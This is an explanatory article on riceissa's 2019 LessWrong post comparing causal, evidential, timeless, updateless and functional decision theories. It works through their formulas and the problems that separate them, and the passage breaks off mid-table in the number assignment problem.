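# riceissa's "Comparison of decision theories" (LessWrong, 2019)

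## What does the post compare, and why was it written?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. Philosophers have proposed several rules for making that choice, each called a decision theory, and these rules can lead to different choices. riceissa (2019) compares nine of them in *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, posted on 16 March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the work on these theories first appeared. riceissa is the username of Issa Rice, who also wrote the first version of Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, a dated list of the field's papers and posts.

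Two of the nine, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), are long-standing rivals in academic philosophy. The other seven come mostly from LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In all seven, the agent asks what would be true if its own decision algorithm gave a different output. A fixed algorithm gives only one output on a given input, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is always 7,336, so the agent is imagining something impossible. riceissa calls this kind of supposition a logical counterfactual.

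After reading "a bunch of papers and posts" on these theories, riceissa felt able to follow the basic ideas but still could not answer some simple questions: how updateless decision theory (UDT) differs from functional decision theory (FDT), why people dropped timeless decision theory (TDT), and, if TDT does worse than FDT, on which decision problem the two give different answers. The last question led to the post's test, which is that two theories that really differ should give different answers on some problem. The post sorts the theories along three dimensions, gives a formula for most of them, and names a problem on which each pair of the main theories disagrees. It concludes that UDT and FDT differ mainly in presentation, once you compare matching versions, and that TDT does worse because its agent updates on its observations before choosing.

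The post is for people with the same confusion, and none of the decision theory in it is new. riceissa was "still learning the basics" and asks in the introduction for corrections, including nitpicks. Readers need to know five standard decision problems and be able to follow an expected-utility formula. For those without this background, riceissa gives a short reading list that includes two chapters of Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* and the main paper on FDT. riceissa also warns that a lot of the older writing on the subject is confusing or unfriendly to beginners.

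### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Most of the disagreement between these theories sits inside one formula. To find the expected utility of an action, you list the possible outcomes, give each a number for how much the agent values it (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. The agent then takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it like this:

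EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an action, x is what the agent has observed, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, and U gives their utilities. P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would occur in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a after observing x. CDT, EDT and FDT all use this formula but differ on how the agent should construct that scenario.

Under EDT, the agent treats each act as evidence about the outcome and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. To evaluate an act, she imagines learning that she did it and asks how likely each outcome is given that news. Under CDT, she chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the same distinction, explaining that the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the option and that causal decision theorists take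 this dependence to be causal, not merely evidential.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two with an example. A rational agent can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you heard that she took the $1, you would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she actually took the $100, then had she taken the $1 instead, she would just be $99 poorer.

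In everyday choices, what an act is evidence of and what it causes usually favor the same option. They favor different options in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time guesses what she will do, puts the million in box B only if the guess is that she will one-box, and leaves.

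The table gives the payoffs and the value each kind of agent assigns to each choice. Dollars stand for utility, and p is the CDT agent's probability that box B is full.

| Choice | Box B full | Box B empty | Value by EDT or FDT | Value by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

For the EDT agent, one-boxing is evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, so box B is 99% likely to be full and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is evidence that box B is empty, so its expected payoff is only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing at one point, but their own payoffs and probabilities give $990,000, the figure they also print for the FDT agent.) With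 these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

For EDT, the result holds only if the agent is not yet certain what she will do, because she cannot condition on an act to which she already assigns probability zero. An EDT agent who was sure from the start that she would two-box would do so.

The CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot change the prediction. Whatever p is, it is the same for both choices, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, and she takes both boxes. The predictor has usually anticipated this reasoning and left box B empty, so she typically gets $1,000.

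The FDT agent reaches the same figures as the EDT agent by different reasoning. The predictor uses an accurate model of her, so the output of her decision function determines both what she does and what the model does. When she imagines the function returning "two boxes", she imagines the prediction changing too. The EDT agent relies only on the correlation between act and prediction. The two theories can therefore disagree when a correlation doesn't come from a prediction, as in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer.

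Defenders of CDT can accept all of this arithmetic and still two-box. They say the predictor is simply rewarding irrational people, and the rational agent isn't at fault for facing a game rigged against her. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that anyone can rig a game like this. A predictor could enrich only people who always pick the alphabetically first option, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory as a result. But they think Newcomb's problem is different, because its predictor responds only to what the agent will decide and not to how she decides it. She can get the million just by predictably taking one box. They also point out that a CDT agent who heard about the game before the prediction would gladly bind herself to one-boxing, which suggests to them that something is wrong with a theory that tells her to two-box later.

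riceissa does not try to settle this dispute. The post takes the accepted answers to the standard problems as given, with the word "correct" in quotation marks, and asks which theories produce them.

### The newer theories and the order in which they appeared

The idea that an agent controls more than a single physical act is easier to see with machines. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. If you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you know what the Venus one shows, though no signal passed between them. You would draw the same conclusion even if you already knew the exact starting state of both machines, because you didn't know the answer to the multiplication, and both displays depend on it. An agent's decision may be similar if a copy of the agent, or a predictor with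 a good model of it, is working through the same reasoning somewhere else.

The theories build on this in slightly different ways. Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of TDT begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and extends this to every other copy or simulation of that computation. An agent following UDT, which Wei Dai proposed, picks the output that does best over all the possible situations it cares about, without using its observations to rule any out first. An FDT agent returns whichever output of its own decision function would yield the best outcome. Logical decision theory (LDT) is the name for the family of theories that use logical counterfactuals, so on riceissa's reading it covers TDT, UDT and FDT.

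Much of what riceissa had to sort out arose because the theories did not come out in a neat sequence, each with a paper explaining what was wrong with the one before. People on LessWrong were discussing TDT by name in 2009, before Yudkowsky had published it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai explained that there seemed to be "little hope" that the theory would appear soon, so Dai put together an alternative from ideas on the forum and some new ones. One commenter on Dai's post complained that people were talking about TDT "as though it refers to something real".

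Dai's post, dated 13 August 2009, was the first full description of what became UDT. Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code and receives an input string containing all its memories and sensory data. For each output it could return, the AI works out how the programs it cares about would then run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. The original text does not contain the term "updateless"; Dai added a note about the name later. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless decision theory* gives a more accessible description, in which a UDT agent should act as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make.

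Yudkowsky's *Ingredients* followed six days after Dai's post, partly to answer Dai's question about why nobody had been told earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty. It was a list of starting ideas, not a full account. Yudkowsky also wrote in it that Dai and Vladimir Nesov may have solved one of TDT's open problems with "their updateless decision theory", so he was already pointing to a possible improvement on TDT before the full version was out.

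The full version, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), presents TDT as an extension of causal decision networks in which the decision-maker is itself one of the computations. Timelines Wiki gives no month for it. On 18 February 2010, Dai published a revision of UDT called UDT1.1, in which the agent chooses a whole policy (an action for every possible observation) instead of one action at a time. The 2009 version then became known as UDT1. Dai proposed UDT2 on a private mailing list in 2011, and public descriptions of it appeared only in 2013 and 2014.

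The FDT paper came out in October 2017, about eight years after Dai's first post, and by then newcomers had plenty of reasons to be confused. Yudkowsky, who wrote the paper with Soares, had invented TDT, yet riceissa considers FDT much closer to Dai's UDT. The names don't show this similarity, since "updateless" describes how an agent treats its observations and "functional" describes what the agent imagines changing. FDT also has one variant that chooses actions and another that chooses policies, which match UDT1 and UDT1.1, but both are called FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the paper mainly to show that FDT beats CDT and EDT. They list Dai's post and the TDT paper among several earlier works with similar ideas, and riceissa found that their paper does a great job of distinguishing FDT from CDT and EDT but does not distinguish the logical-counterfactual theories from one another.

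Some of this confusion has persisted. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), which covers the same subject more technically, grew out of discussions in which its author asked LessWrong readers how to score a gamble whose probabilities are already known. People often replied with FDT and UDT, which are mostly about where the probabilities should come from.

### Earlier comparisons

riceissa was not the first to try to put these theories in order, and the post links to four earlier attempts. The main complaint is that existing comparisons either do not focus on the logical-counterfactual theories or predate the terms FDT and LDT.

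The most recent earlier comparison was LessWrong user somervta's *Decision-theoretic problems and Theories; An (Incomplete) comparative list* (2018), published eight months before riceissa's post. It was meant to become an exhaustive list of decision problems, with each major theory's answer to each one. This is close to what riceissa wanted, and riceissa calls it "useful and modern". But it leaves out the different versions of UDT and FDT, so it doesn't show where UDT1 and UDT1.1 give different answers.

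*A comprehensive list of decision theories* (Oesterheld, 2017) tries to list and roughly categorise every alternative to CDT and EDT, "including obscure, unpublished ones". riceissa was unsure whether Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein or both had written it. It first appeared in June 2017, four months before the FDT paper. riceissa doesn't criticise the list and says only that its aim is different from the post's. Someone who wants to distinguish a handful of near-identical theories needs columns chosen for that purpose.

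Daniel Hintze's paper *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, from April 2014, is the most similar to the post. It compares EDT, CDT, TDT and UDT on the same decision problems, but it predates the terms FDT and LDT, and the only version of UDT it covers is UDT1.1. riceissa still relied on it heavily, and it is the main source for the post's account of TDT. riceissa had skimmed Yudkowsky's own TDT paper some time before but did not go back to it while writing.

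The remaining item is riceissa's own *Timeline of decision theory* (Rice, 2017), which lists theories and problems by date but, as riceissa admits, "doesn't really compare them". It also doesn't fully answer the question about TDT, since its list of missing entries still includes the date TDT "officially" became obsolete.

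## How do the three dimensions tell the theories apart?

riceissa sorts the theories by asking three things about each one. What kind of option does the agent search through to find the best one? Does she update on her observations before evaluating those options? And when she imagines taking an option, what exactly does she suppose?

| Theory | Outermost iteration | Updateless? | Type of counterfactual |
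|---|---|---|---|
| UDT1 | action | yes | logical |
| UDT1.1 | policy | yes | logical |
| UDT2 | algorithm | yes | logical |
| FDT-action | action | yes | logical |
| FDT-policy | policy | yes | logical |
| LDT | unspecified | unspecified | logical |
| TDT | action | no | logical |
| CDT | action | no | causal |
| EDT | action | no | conditional |

UDT1 and FDT-action have identical rows, and so do UDT1.1 and FDT-policy. TDT differs from FDT-action only on updating, and CDT differs from EDT only in the type of counterfactual. LDT is a family of theories defined by the principle "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm" (quoted from the reference page *Logical decision theories*). This principle doesn't specify what the agent searches over or whether she updates, so LDT has two open cells. riceissa knew very little about UDT2 and partly guessed its row.

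riceissa also names some dimensions that the post leaves out, such as whether a theory relies on graphs and whether an agent following it would want to rewrite herself to follow a different one. riceissa's guess was that this second property, known as reflective consistency, follows from the three in the table.

### The formulas

You can read most of the table straight off the expected-utility formulas. Here are the five main ones in a single notation:

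- EDT: EDT(P, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(oⱼ | OBS = x, ACT = a)
- CDT: CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(oⱼ | OBS = x, do(ACT = a))
- TDT: TDT(P, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(oⱼ | OBS = x, true(TDT(P, x) = a))
- FDT-action: FDT(P, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(oⱼ | true(FDT(P, x) = a))
- FDT-policy: FDT(P) = argmax over π ∈ Π of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(oⱼ | true(FDT(P) = π))

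P is the agent's probability distribution, which represents her beliefs, and x is what she has observed. A is the set of actions open to her, and a is one of them. Π is the set of policies, and π is one of them. "Argmax over a ∈ A" means the action in A that makes the rest of the expression largest. The outcomes oⱼ and their utilities U(oⱼ) are as before, and Σⱼ sums over all the outcomes.

The theories differ most in P(oⱼ | …), the probability of outcome oⱼ given whatever comes after the bar. OBS and ACT are the variables for the agent's observation and action. G is a graph showing which variables cause which. "Do" and "true" are two ways of supposing something, explained below.

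The EDT, CDT and FDT-action formulas come from Yudkowsky and Soares. riceissa translated the TDT formula from the notation in Hintze's paper, and built the FDT-policy formula from the FDT paper's notation and a trick from Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

### Actions, policies and algorithms

The first column depends on what is written under argmax. If it is a ∈ A, the agent compares actions and the theory returns an action. If it is π ∈ Π, the agent compares policies and the theory returns a policy, which the agent still has to apply to its observation to get an action.

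Suppose an agent will see either rain or sun, and can take an umbrella or leave it at home. If she selects actions, she compares those two options after seeing rain. If she selects policies, she compares four: always take it, never take it, take it only in rain, and take it only in sun. She then picks the best policy and does what it prescribes for rain. Both methods lead to the same act here. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer selecting policies, though the equations in their paper use actions. They say in a footnote that the difference matters only in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" that the paper doesn't cover.

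The FDT-policy formula above differs slightly from the one in the post. riceissa originally wrote the agent's action as (FDT(P, x))(x), which includes the observation x twice, and the supposition as FDT(P, x) = π. More than six years later, the LessWrong user Gurkenglas asked whether the second x was a mistake. riceissa replied that the second x has to stay, because FDT-policy returns a policy, which must be applied to the observation to get an action. But the first x probably shouldn't be there, riceissa said, since the agent may not need to know her observation to suppose that she follows a certain policy. Removing it changes the supposition to FDT(P) = π and the action to FDT(P)(x).

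riceissa had not thought about the post for many years and warned that this reply could be wrong, but the corrected version does fit the idea of policy selection better. If the function took x as an input, it would have a separate output for each observation, and nothing in the notation would force all of those outputs to be the same policy. Gurkenglas found a similar problem in the UDT1.1 formula that riceissa had quoted from Hintze, where the left side should be an action and the right side is a policy. riceissa agreed. Neither slip changes the table, because in both formulas the agent still searches over policies.

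The remaining possibility is to search over whole algorithms, as riceissa thinks UDT2 does. Cole Wyeth's *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* makes a similar division between finding the best actions ("action theory"), the best policies ("policy theory"), and the best agents to carry out those policies ("agent theory"). Wyeth noted the resemblance in a comment on riceissa's post.

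Wyeth instead sorts theories by what about the agent can affect the environment. In action theory, the agent is separate from the world and affects it only through her actions. In policy theory, information about her policy may also affect the world in other ways, as it does when a predictor simulates her. In agent theory, she is simply part of the world. This changes how some theories are classified. riceissa classes EDT as selecting actions, while Wyeth says it is sometimes a policy theory, because one of the two ways of extending EDT to a sequence of choices is closer to choosing a policy. FDT can also be classified differently, since *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) treats it as a search over programs.

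### Three ways to suppose an action

The last column depends on how the formula represents the agent taking an option. In EDT, this is written ACT = a and comes after the conditioning bar, just as the observation does.

In CDT it is do(ACT = a). The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, works on the graph G. The agent sets ACT to a, follows the arrows leading out of ACT, and recalculates every variable she reaches. Every other variable keeps its old probability. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from her action to the contents of box B, so p was the same for both choices.

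In TDT and both versions of FDT, the agent supposes something about the output of her algorithm. The FDT graph for Newcomb's problem has a variable for that output, and both her action and the prediction depend on it.

If the agent's action causes everything that correlates with it, then all three suppositions give the same expected utilities and the theories agree.

### Why the agent has to imagine something impossible

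A CDT agent can imagine acting differently without contradiction, because her body could have moved another way and the "do" operator cuts the link between the act and whatever produced it. It is harder for an agent to imagine her algorithm giving a different output, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI explains in a comment on riceissa's post. Suppose an agent is choosing between A and B and will choose A. Anyone who examined her source code closely enough could work out that it returns A, and that "the agent chooses B" is therefore logically inconsistent. She still has to ask how good B would be, because she arrives at A by comparing it with B.

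The usual tools don't work here. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "if I choose B, I get a million dollars" and "if I choose B, I get nothing" would both be true. Conditioning on B also fails if the agent gives B a probability of zero, as it did for the EDT agent who was already certain of her choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant meant to avoid this problem, in which the agent imagines using a different algorithm instead of imagining a different output from her own. She works out how well she would do with each of a list of other decision functions, then copies the best. They reject the variant because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is predicting the function she actually uses. It isn't enough for her to imagine using another function. She has to imagine the predictor predicting as if her actual function behaved like the other one, which is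 the same impossible supposition she was trying to avoid.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of the FDT paper, suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is not a contradiction, since there could be agents who choose A, whether or not they follow FDT. The paper objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they assume an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and hold this fixed in everything she imagines. The objection seems fair, because their argument against the variant shows that any replacement has to let the prediction change along with the choice, but not that only a contradiction can do this.

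In the comments on riceissa's post, Chris_Leong asked why UDT needs this when most of the familiar problems seem solvable without it. Dai replied that it is needed just to define what it means for an agent to condition on her own decision. Dai thinks treating "I" as a basic ingredient of the theory "runs into all kinds of problems", and so replaces "I make this decision" with a statement of the form "source code X outputs action/policy Y". To condition on that statement, the agent needs probabilities for logical facts she hasn't worked out. Abram Demski, a researcher on these theories, added that you can also set UDT up as an ordinary game, which handles many of the standard problems. But this takes for granted which part of the world is the agent.

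### How the theories write it down

riceissa found four notations for a logical counterfactual, two of them in the FDT paper, one in Hintze and one on Arbital. They differ mostly in their symbols, and none of them comes with a procedure for working out what would follow from a false statement about an algorithm.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai leaves this job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Call the AI's source code S, its input X and a possible output Y. Some of the programs the AI cares about call S directly, so they will receive Y. Others may call a different piece of code that always gives the same answers as S, and Dai counts the effects on them too. The AI usually can't work all of this out with certainty, so the subroutine gives it a probability distribution P_Y over the possible execution histories E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, one for each program. It then returns the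 Y that maximises

Σ P_Y(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩) · U(⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩)

Dai doesn't say how the subroutine works. The post describes handling logical uncertainty as an open problem and assumes that the AI has some way of doing it.

Yudkowsky and Soares start with the "true" operator, which takes a logical sentence and changes the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which the sentence is true. Their example is the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They then admit that "it's not clear how to define a true operator", and get around the problem by giving the agent more to start with. A CDT agent receives a graph of causes. An FDT agent receives a graph G which also shows how changing the output of a mathematical function would change everything else. With that graph she can use Pearl's "do" operator again, and the formula for FDT-action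 becomes:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a ∈ A of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) · P(oⱼ | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

FDT now appears on both sides, which looks circular. On the left it is the answer the agent is trying to compute, while on the right it is the name of a variable in her model that stands for that answer. The paper underlines P, G and x on the right to mark the difference. The agent can have a variable for a number without knowing the number, just as you can write "the answer to 6,288 + 1,048" before doing the sum. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves, so the model can include this variable without contradiction.

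The formula can't be used until someone supplies the graph. Pearl has explained how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for the wider kind of graph that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory. They are optimistic, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about statements that may turn out to be contradictions, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. These examples show that rough methods exist, but they don't provide a definition. For now, "logical" in the table describes what kind of thing the agent supposes, not an agreed way of working out the consequences.

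### What "updateless" means

A theory is updateless in riceissa's sense if OBS = x does not appear after the bar. The only real difference between the formulas for TDT and FDT-action is that TDT's has this term there. The TDT agent rules out every possibility that conflicts with what she has seen, then looks for the best output. The FDT agent looks for the best output using the probabilities she had before she saw anything. riceissa compares this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where you choose the principles for a society as if you didn't know who you would be in it. Whether a theory is updateless makes no difference in problems without observations.

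An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In the FDT-action formula, the observation x appears inside FDT(P, x). Yudkowsky and Soares explain that when the observation changes from x to y, a CDT agent conditions on OBS = y instead of OBS = x, while an FDT agent intervenes on a different variable, the output of her function for input y instead of input x. Those two outputs can differ, so she can take the umbrella when she sees rain and leave it when she sees sun. This is even clearer in FDT-policy, where a policy lists an action for every observation.

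*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* makes the same point about policies and distinguishes updateless agents from "resolute" ones. A resolute agent updates her beliefs as she learns but still carries out her earlier plan. "Updateless" describes the point of view from which an agent chooses her policy, and doesn't by itself determine what happens if she later disagrees with that policy.

UDT1's formula makes it harder to see that the agent isn't updating, because the calculation still uses her input X. riceissa relies on Dai's remark that "Bayesian updating is not done explicitly in this decision theory". Dai supports this with an example in which the AI never updates but makes the same predictions as an updating agent.

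An urn contains 5 red and 5 white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, the AI gives a probability q that the next ball will be red. It scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white, so a wrong prediction scores lower the more confident it was. The goal is the highest average score over all 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the balls could be drawn.

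Say the first ball was red, and the AI is choosing q for the second draw. Half of all the orders start with a white ball. In those orders the AI never receives the input "one red ball so far", so its choice of q for that input has no effect on their scores. In the orders that start with red, 4 of the 9 remaining balls are red. The part of the average score that depends on q is therefore

½ × [4/9 × log₂ q + 5/9 × log₂(1 − q)]

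This is highest when q = 4/9, which is the Bayesian answer. An updating agent would have ruled out the orders that start with white and doubled the weight of the others. That removes the ½ at the front and leaves the best q unchanged. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red, and the AI's first three predictions are 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375, the share of red balls left each time. After seven draws no red balls remain, and it predicts 0.

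The updateless AI gets the same answer here because nothing in the orders that start with white depends on what it would say after seeing red. Suppose those orders contained a predictor who worked out what the AI would have said after seeing red, and paid it accordingly. The AI's choice of q would then affect its score in those orders too, so it would have to consider them. An updating agent would still ignore them, so it might choose a different q. Counterfactual mugging has this structure, which is why TDT and FDT give different answers to it.

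## Which problem separates each pair of theories?

The post's table of disagreements combines UDT1.1 with FDT-policy in one entry and UDT1 with FDT-action in another, because riceissa knows of no problem that separates the theories within either entry, though riceissa asks readers to share any they know. The table therefore has five entries, and four problems are enough to separate all ten pairs of entries.

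| | UDT1 / FDT-action | TDT | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UDT1.1 / FDT-policy** | Number assignment | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker | Newcomb's problem |
| **UDT1 / FDT-action** | – | Counterfactual mugging | Parfit's hitchhiker | Newcomb's problem |
| **TDT** | – | – | Parfit's hitchhiker | Newcomb's problem |
| **EDT** | – | – | – | Newcomb's problem |

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from all the other theories, because a CDT agent takes both boxes and an agent following any of the others takes one. For the other three problems, the post gives each theory's answer but not the calculation behind it.

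### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

These are Yudkowsky and Soares's figures. They don't work out the totals, but you can do so by comparing an agent who would pay on arrival with one who wouldn't:

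| What she would do in the city | Driver reads her correctly (99%) | Driver misreads her (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Gets a ride and pays: −$1,000 | Dies: −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | Dies: −$1,000,000 | Gets a free ride: $0 | −$990,000 |

Before the driver decides, it is far better to be an agent who would pay, but after the ride, paying only costs the agent $1,000. An EDT agent conditions on being in the city, so her choice is no longer evidence about whether she gets rescued, and learning that she had paid would only be bad news. She would therefore refuse to pay, and the driver, who can usually tell, leaves her behind. A CDT agent does the same. UDT and FDT agents don't condition on having arrived, so they compare the two rows of the table and pay.

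Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the same problem as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills box B only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. The match is exact if you count the $1,000 that the hitchhiker has in the bank. Assuming the agent takes the $1,000 whenever box B is empty, taking one box is worth $990,010 in advance and taking both is worth $11,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as for the hitchhiker.

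Many people think you should pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, but the most common view of the transparent Newcomb problem is that you should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains the difference. The Newcomb story draws attention to a pile of money, while the hitchhiker story draws attention to dying in a desert, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They think the agent should one-box, partly because EDT and CDT agents would both commit to it if they had advance notice. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into box B. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to commit now to doing something that would be irrational later.

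The theories disagree about the driver because of updating, not the type of counterfactual they use. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) compares evidential, causal and functional theories, each in a version that updates on observations and a version that doesn't. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, all three updating versions take both boxes and all three updateless versions take one. An EDT agent who didn't update would therefore pay the driver too.

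### Counterfactual mugging

A reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. Should she pay?

The amounts come from Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where the request comes on heads. riceissa and Hintze put it on tails, as here. (Hintze calls the problem the Curious Benefactor and makes the prize a million.)

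With a perfect predictor, an agent who would pay loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time, for an average gain of $4,950. An agent who would refuse gets nothing either way. Paying still has the higher average with a much less accurate predictor. Dai requires only that choosing to pay makes a favourable prediction more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", and with these amounts the margin must exceed one percentage point. If the predictor is equally good at spotting payers and refusers, any accuracy above 50.5% is enough.

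In counterfactual mugging, UDT and FDT agents pay because they never rule out heads. Hintze explains, in a passage that riceissa quotes, that a TDT agent who sees tails realises it is in the branch "where there is no possibility of getting a million". Paying would only lose it money, so it refuses. EDT and CDT agents refuse for the same reason, but riceissa needs this problem only to separate TDT from UDT and FDT, because easier problems already separate EDT and CDT from them.

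Before the flip, the TDT agent would instead have bound herself to pay, because with no observation to condition on, her formula is the same as FDT-action's. Soares and Fallenstein use this kind of conflict to argue for choosing policies in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They point out that an agent who picks a policy can always pick the one an updating agent would follow, while the reverse isn't always possible, and conclude that the policy-chooser does better whenever the two differ.

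This is true if you measure "better" before the coin lands. An agent who has already seen tails loses $100 by paying and gets nothing back, and someone who thinks that only the actual situation matters can reject measuring from before the toss.

The post's answers assume that the agent ignores the possibility that she is a simulation. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent seeing tails. An agent who sees tails then can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, and if she is, paying earns the real agent $10,000. If she cares about the real agent's money, even a 1% chance of being the simulation is about enough to make paying worthwhile, whether or not she updates.

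### Does a TDT agent pay the driver?

According to the post, a TDT agent refuses to hand over the $100 in counterfactual mugging but pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. This looks odd because the agent updates on its observation in both problems, and each time it then seems to have nothing to gain by paying. It looks odder still given MacDermott and colleagues' results, in which every updating agent takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

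The answer depends on the order in which she does two things: updating on what she sees, and supposing that her algorithm gives a different output. Here are the two possible orders, using □→ for "if this were so, that would follow":

- Update first: P(true(TDT(P, x) = a) □→ oⱼ | OBS = x)
- Hold the observation fixed: P(oⱼ | OBS = x, true(TDT(P, x) = a))

Suppose the agent always expected to pay, and now finds herself in the city. If she updates on this first, she learns that the driver read her correctly. She then considers what would change if her algorithm output "refuse". A driver who reads her correctly would have seen that she would refuse, and would have left her in the desert. So in the scenario she is considering, she was never rescued, although she has already seen the rescue happen.

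If she holds the observation fixed, she considers only scenarios in which she reaches the city, so she is rescued whatever she supposes about her output.

| Supposed output | Update first | Hold the observation fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| What the TDT agent does | Pays | Refuses |

In counterfactual mugging, it makes no difference whether she updates first. Unlike the rescue, the coin flip doesn't depend on her algorithm, so the coin stays tails in every scenario she imagines, and she refuses the $100 either way. The post's two answers for TDT are therefore consistent if she updates first.

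Even then, she pays only if she wasn't almost certain beforehand that she would refuse. An agent who was certain would conclude from her arrival that the driver had misread her. A driver who misreads people rescues those who would refuse and abandons those who would pay, so she would refuse. If the driver is 99% accurate, she needs to have put her chance of paying at just over 1% beforehand. An FDT agent doesn't have this problem, because arriving never changes her estimate of the driver's accuracy.

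The sources on TDT mostly support updating first. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves and both CDT and EDT get wrong. The formula there puts the whole supposition before the bar and "rest of universe" after it, which matches the first order above. Hintze's formula, as riceissa copies it, has the same form. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper is less helpful because it describes the procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm to make room for some extra steps.

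riceissa's translation of Hintze's formula introduced the difficulty by putting OBS = x and the supposition side by side after the bar, which in Pearl's notation means holding the observation fixed. Read literally, riceissa's version of TDT tells the agent not to pay the driver, contrary to the post's own table. MacDermott and colleagues' "updateful FDT" provides an independent check because it has the same structure as riceissa's formula. It tells the agent to take both transparent boxes, which amounts to refusing to pay the driver. They don't call it TDT, and as far as they know nobody had published such a theory before.

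The table's answer is right for TDT as Yudkowsky and Hintze present it, but the formula in the post doesn't produce that answer, so the update-first version is the better one to implement. With the literal formula, the smoking lesion problem would separate TDT from EDT, because it involves no observation and the order can't matter.

### The number assignment problem

The problem that separates the remaining pair, UDT1 and UDT1.1, is the one that led Dai to introduce UDT1.1. A predictor tells the agent that it has just copied her and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy sees her own number and chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

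A UDT1 agent who sees the number 1 asks what would follow if her algorithm returned A for that input. In particular, what would it return for the input 2? Dai considers two possibilities:

- Returning A for 1 implies returning A for 2. By symmetry, B implies B. Both options then look worthless, although the copies could easily have earned $10 each.
- Returning A for 1 implies returning B for 2. By symmetry, B implies A. Both options then look equally good, so she might as well choose A. The other copy goes through the same reasoning and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

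A UDT1.1 agent puts her number aside and compares whole policies first:

| Output for 1 | Output for 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
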